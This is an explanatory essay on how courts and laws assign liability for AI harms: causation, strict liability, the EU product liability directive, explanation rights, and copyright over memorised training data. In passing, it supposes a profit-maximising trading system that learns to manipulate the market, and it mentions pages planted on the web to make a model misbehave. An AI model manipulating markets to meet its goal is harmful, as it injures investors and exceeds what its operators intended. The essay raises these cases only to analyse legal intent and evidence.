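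It can be hard to tell who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Coeckelbergh lists the software's developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the state of Arizona as possibly responsible. Many people may have handled the software and the data over several years, and nobody can divide the responsibility fairly without a record of who did what and when.

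The records needed to assign responsibility mostly show who chose the data, who approved the release, and who knew about earlier faults. A company can keep these records without calculating the influence of a single training example, and they usually matter more for blame than that calculation would. If a manager had approved a car after watching it fail to respond to pedestrians in a test, a court would hardly need to know which training images caused the fault.

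### Intent and causation in court

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that opaque AI defeats two of the most common tests courts use to link people to harm. One concerns intent. If a firm tells a trading system to maximise profit and it learns to manipulate the market, nothing in its instructions shows that anyone at the firm wanted this. Someone who challenges an American law or official decision as racially unequal generally has to prove that the government meant to discriminate. A judge who follows a biased sentencing program may not have meant to discriminate, and the program has no intentions.

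The other test concerns causation. Courts often limit liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, but even a system's creator may be unable to foresee what it will do. In some cases the victim must also show that a particular wrong led to the loss. Bathaee imagines an investor whose AI system bought shares in a company that had lied about a research project. The investor has to prove that the system relied on the lie. An expert could change the false figures and see whether the system would still have bought the shares, but only if the investor had kept a copy of the system as it was when it bought them.

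That experiment requires the old weights and input, but no training data. It addresses inference opacity, which is easier to reduce after the event than training opacity. Bathaee's argument is strongest for what he calls *strong black boxes*, systems whose decisions nobody can analyse even afterwards, and he admits that these are an idealisation. Anyone with a saved copy of a model can vary its input and watch the output. In practice, the investor is more likely to lose because nobody saved a copy, especially if the system was learning continually.

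*Strict liability* is one way to avoid both tests. It makes people who create certain risks pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that the victim has to prove that the risk led to the harm, but not that anyone did anything wrong. Bathaee rejects strict liability as a general rule for AI. He argues that developers can neither guard against harm they cannot foresee nor buy the right amount of insurance for it, and that only large companies could afford the risk.

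Bathaee's objection about insurance is weak when the injury rate is known, because an insurer needs to know how often harm occurs, not why each injury happened. If delivery robots injure one person in every 100,000 deliveries and the average claim is $50,000, 50 cents per delivery covers the claims. The objection is stronger for a new system, or one that changes every week, because nobody has a reliable injury rate for it.

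Bathaee would instead make the legal test depend on how transparent and independent the system is. When a person uses an AI system for advice, a court would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on a system the person understood so poorly. When the system acts alone, its creator or user would be liable for carelessness in testing or deploying it, and strict liability would perhaps apply only to the most dangerous uses. A court could apply these rules without knowing how any training example affected the system's output.

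### Compensation when the cause is uncertain

Courts had to deal with untraceable causes long before they heard cases about neural networks. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued drug companies, saying that a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy had harmed them. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and the women could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. The Supreme Court of California allowed them to claim from each company according to its share of the market, so a company with 20% of sales would pay 20% of the damages.

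This solution is hard to apply to training data. It was fair because the pills were interchangeable, and a company's sales were a good measure of the risk it had created. Documents differ from one another, so a supplier of 20% of a model's training text may have supplied all of the text behind a harmful answer, or none of it.

European courts have accepted another kind of indirect proof. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2015 the court held that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even if nobody had proved a fault in that device. In 2017 it allowed national courts to infer from strong circumstantial evidence that a vaccine had caused an illness, although scientists had not agreed that it could.

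The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a new law on defective products, extends this approach to software. It covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them. But once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it.

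In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and it injures a child while galloping around an apartment. Matthias asks whether anyone is responsible. Under the directive, the child's parents would not have to find out which of the robot's earlier runs had led it to gallop. They could argue that people are entitled to expect a toy not to run into children. The court would have to take into account the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning after it was sold.

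The manufacturer would have two main defences. It could try to show that the defect probably arose after the sale, but this fails if the defect is due to software still under the manufacturer's control. It could also try to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow *anyone* to discover the defect. Saying that its engineers could not read the weights would not be enough, since they might have found the defect by running the robot in a test apartment for a month.

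The directive also has gaps. It covers only death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, so it does not help a refused loan applicant or the executive on the 34th floor. Manufacturers also have to disclose only the evidence they possess. If a manufacturer has deleted its training logs, the injured person must make her case without them.

### Explaining decisions and listing data

A refused applicant in Europe can turn to data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check had rated the customer a poor credit risk. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had actually used their data. The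 court said that a complicated formula would not be enough, but that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The bank's analyst found this out by changing the applicant's address, without tracing the score to any past borrower. Such an explanation may therefore be legally adequate and still omit the mistyped record that led the model to give lower scores to applicants from her street.

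Other laws on training data require only lists and summaries. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template that covers the main datasets and the websites they used most. A California law, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their datasets, including the data's sources and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. A photographer might learn from such a summary that a developer had collected data from a site that hosts her pictures. She would not learn whether any of them had affected an output, but she would have a reason to ask for payment or to sue over the collection itself.

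### When a model is itself a copy

More than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse developers of generative AI of infringing copyright, according to Lemley and Cooper. Most concern copying works to train models. Courts have to decide what the developer copied and whether the law allowed it, and the model's later outputs may matter little to either question. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, to settle a case about books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Nobody had to estimate how much any of the books had influenced Claude.

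A newer question is whether the trained model contains a copy of a work. If it does, everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, even if they never use the model to reproduce the work. American courts have generally rejected the argument that a model infringes copyright just because its developers trained it on someone's work. They have not yet ruled on whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it.

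A court cannot settle this by looking for the work in the weights. Lemley and Cooper stress that companies typically don't know where it is and are not hiding its location. The American definition of a copy is also little help because, read literally, it covers only copies made with the author's permission, which would make infringement impossible.

Lemley and Cooper therefore compare models with more familiar things. A computer file of a novel is a copy, although it consists of ones and zeros, because a machine can turn it back into the novel. A word processor can also produce every *Harry Potter* book, but only if someone types it in. The difference lies in how much of the work the user has to supply. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to get the work out, a result they find unsatisfying as policy. By that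 test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but not *Sandman Slim*. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.)

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025. In a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights organisation, a Munich court found that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, which had also appeared in its outputs. In London, the High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The judge accepted that the model's weights do not directly store the pixels of training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on the weights.

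The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts considered different models, media and evidence. Neither ruling is final, as OpenAI's case is under appeal and the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Getty had earlier dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Influence scores would not have helped, since they don't show where a model was trained.

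Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, object that people confuse memorisation, a technical property of a model, with copying in the legal sense. Lemley and Cooper report that Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the recognisable image appears only after a separate step of inference. Lemley and Cooper reply that the model produces the text itself, without such a step, and that careful experiments rule out the possibility that the user's prompt supplied it. Their reply is convincing about what the model stores, but more experiments will not settle whether the law *should* treat that kind of storage as a copy.

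### Copying or coincidence

An output that merely resembles an earlier work is harder to judge than a memorised one. Copyright allows people to create something similar independently, so a court has to decide whether the likeness came from copying. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that courts could settle this with attribution if it worked. But he thinks Dai and Gifford's findings on attribution decay are a reason to expect it to fail for the models people care about, and that courts will need "other methods for assessing copying".

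Courts already have ways to infer copying without direct evidence. When nobody saw a songwriter copy a tune, courts ask whether the songwriter had heard it and whether the two songs are too similar to be a coincidence. For a model, a list of training data can show that the developer had the work. Tests on books published after training, like the one Cooper and colleagues ran, show how rarely a model produces a long matching passage by chance. These methods work well for a page of text and badly for a style or a mood, but copyright generally does not protect styles.

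In the same announcement, Gifford goes further and says that if outputs have nothing to do with any individual piece of training data, this matters for fair use and for whether the outputs count as new works. He wants companies to redesign their models so that they can show that the outputs are not derivatives of individual works. But a model redesigned this way could still copy a film poster that had many duplicates in the training data, so a court would do better to compare the output with the poster.

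### Paying creators by influence

Gifford also asks how authors can be paid when nobody can attribute a model's outputs to them. Some people would like to pay each creator according to the estimated influence of their work, but the amounts would depend heavily on the estimation method. For their identical records, Ana and Bo would get nothing under the counterfactual test and half the money each under Data Shapley. If Bo submitted his record three times, Data Shapley would give him three quarters of the money even though he had added nothing new, because it would split the credit equally among the four identical records.

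Another obstacle is that tracing one answer with MAGIC would cost far more than any royalty. Cheaper methods give only estimates, which creators would have good reason to dispute if their income depended on them.

Some AI systems avoid the problem by looking up sources when they answer. In a Creative Commons article, *Attribution in the Age of AI*, Hardinges and Bejan (2026) argue that this gives good reason for optimism about crediting sources. Claude, for example, can divide the documents it retrieves into numbered pieces and cite the ones that support its claims. Software can count these citations, so a publisher could charge for each one. Models from the company Pleias write their answers and the supporting quotations together, which is more flexible but does not guarantee that every quotation is exact.

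Hardinges and Bejan cite a study in which leading chatbots with search gave no source in more than 30% of their answers. Even when a chatbot does cite a source, the citation shows where a reader can check the claim but doesn't show where the model learned it. The model might have given the same answer from its weights alone, without citing anyone. Paying per citation therefore compensates people whose work a system consults, but not those whose work was only used to train it.

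For training, a flat fee agreed in advance is simpler. It does not reflect how much each work mattered, but neither did the payment of about $3,000 per book. If a system kept each collection in a separate module, as FlexOlmo does, its operator could also pay each owner according to how often the system used their module. This would work for a newspaper that owns an archive, but not for the author of one article in it.

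### Disputes about particular records

Courts don't need to trace an output to training data to decide whether a robot was unsafe, whether a bank explained a loan refusal or whether a developer copied books without permission. They do need a trace when a claim depends on the effect of particular data. A manufacturer that has paid damages may want to recover the money from a supplier whose data it blames. A prosecutor may have to show that pages someone planted on the web made a model misbehave. An applicant who was refused a loan may want to sue the company whose clerk mistyped a borrower's postcode in the training data.

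Civil courts generally ask only whether something is more likely than not, so the trace does not have to be perfect. Suppose the bank no longer has the random numbers from its training run, so an expert trains the model from 100 new random starts, and 90 of the resulting models refuse the applicant. The expert then corrects the postcode and repeats the training from the same starts. If 60 of those 90 models now accept her, the error made the difference in two thirds of the refusals, and probably in hers. If only 30 accept her, she will probably lose.

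A small lending model may train in minutes, so 200 training runs are feasible. That many runs would be impractical for a large language model, and an expert would have to rely on influence estimates that nobody has shown to work for a full training run. If the bank has deleted the training data, neither side can run the test, and the case may depend on which side has the burden of proof.
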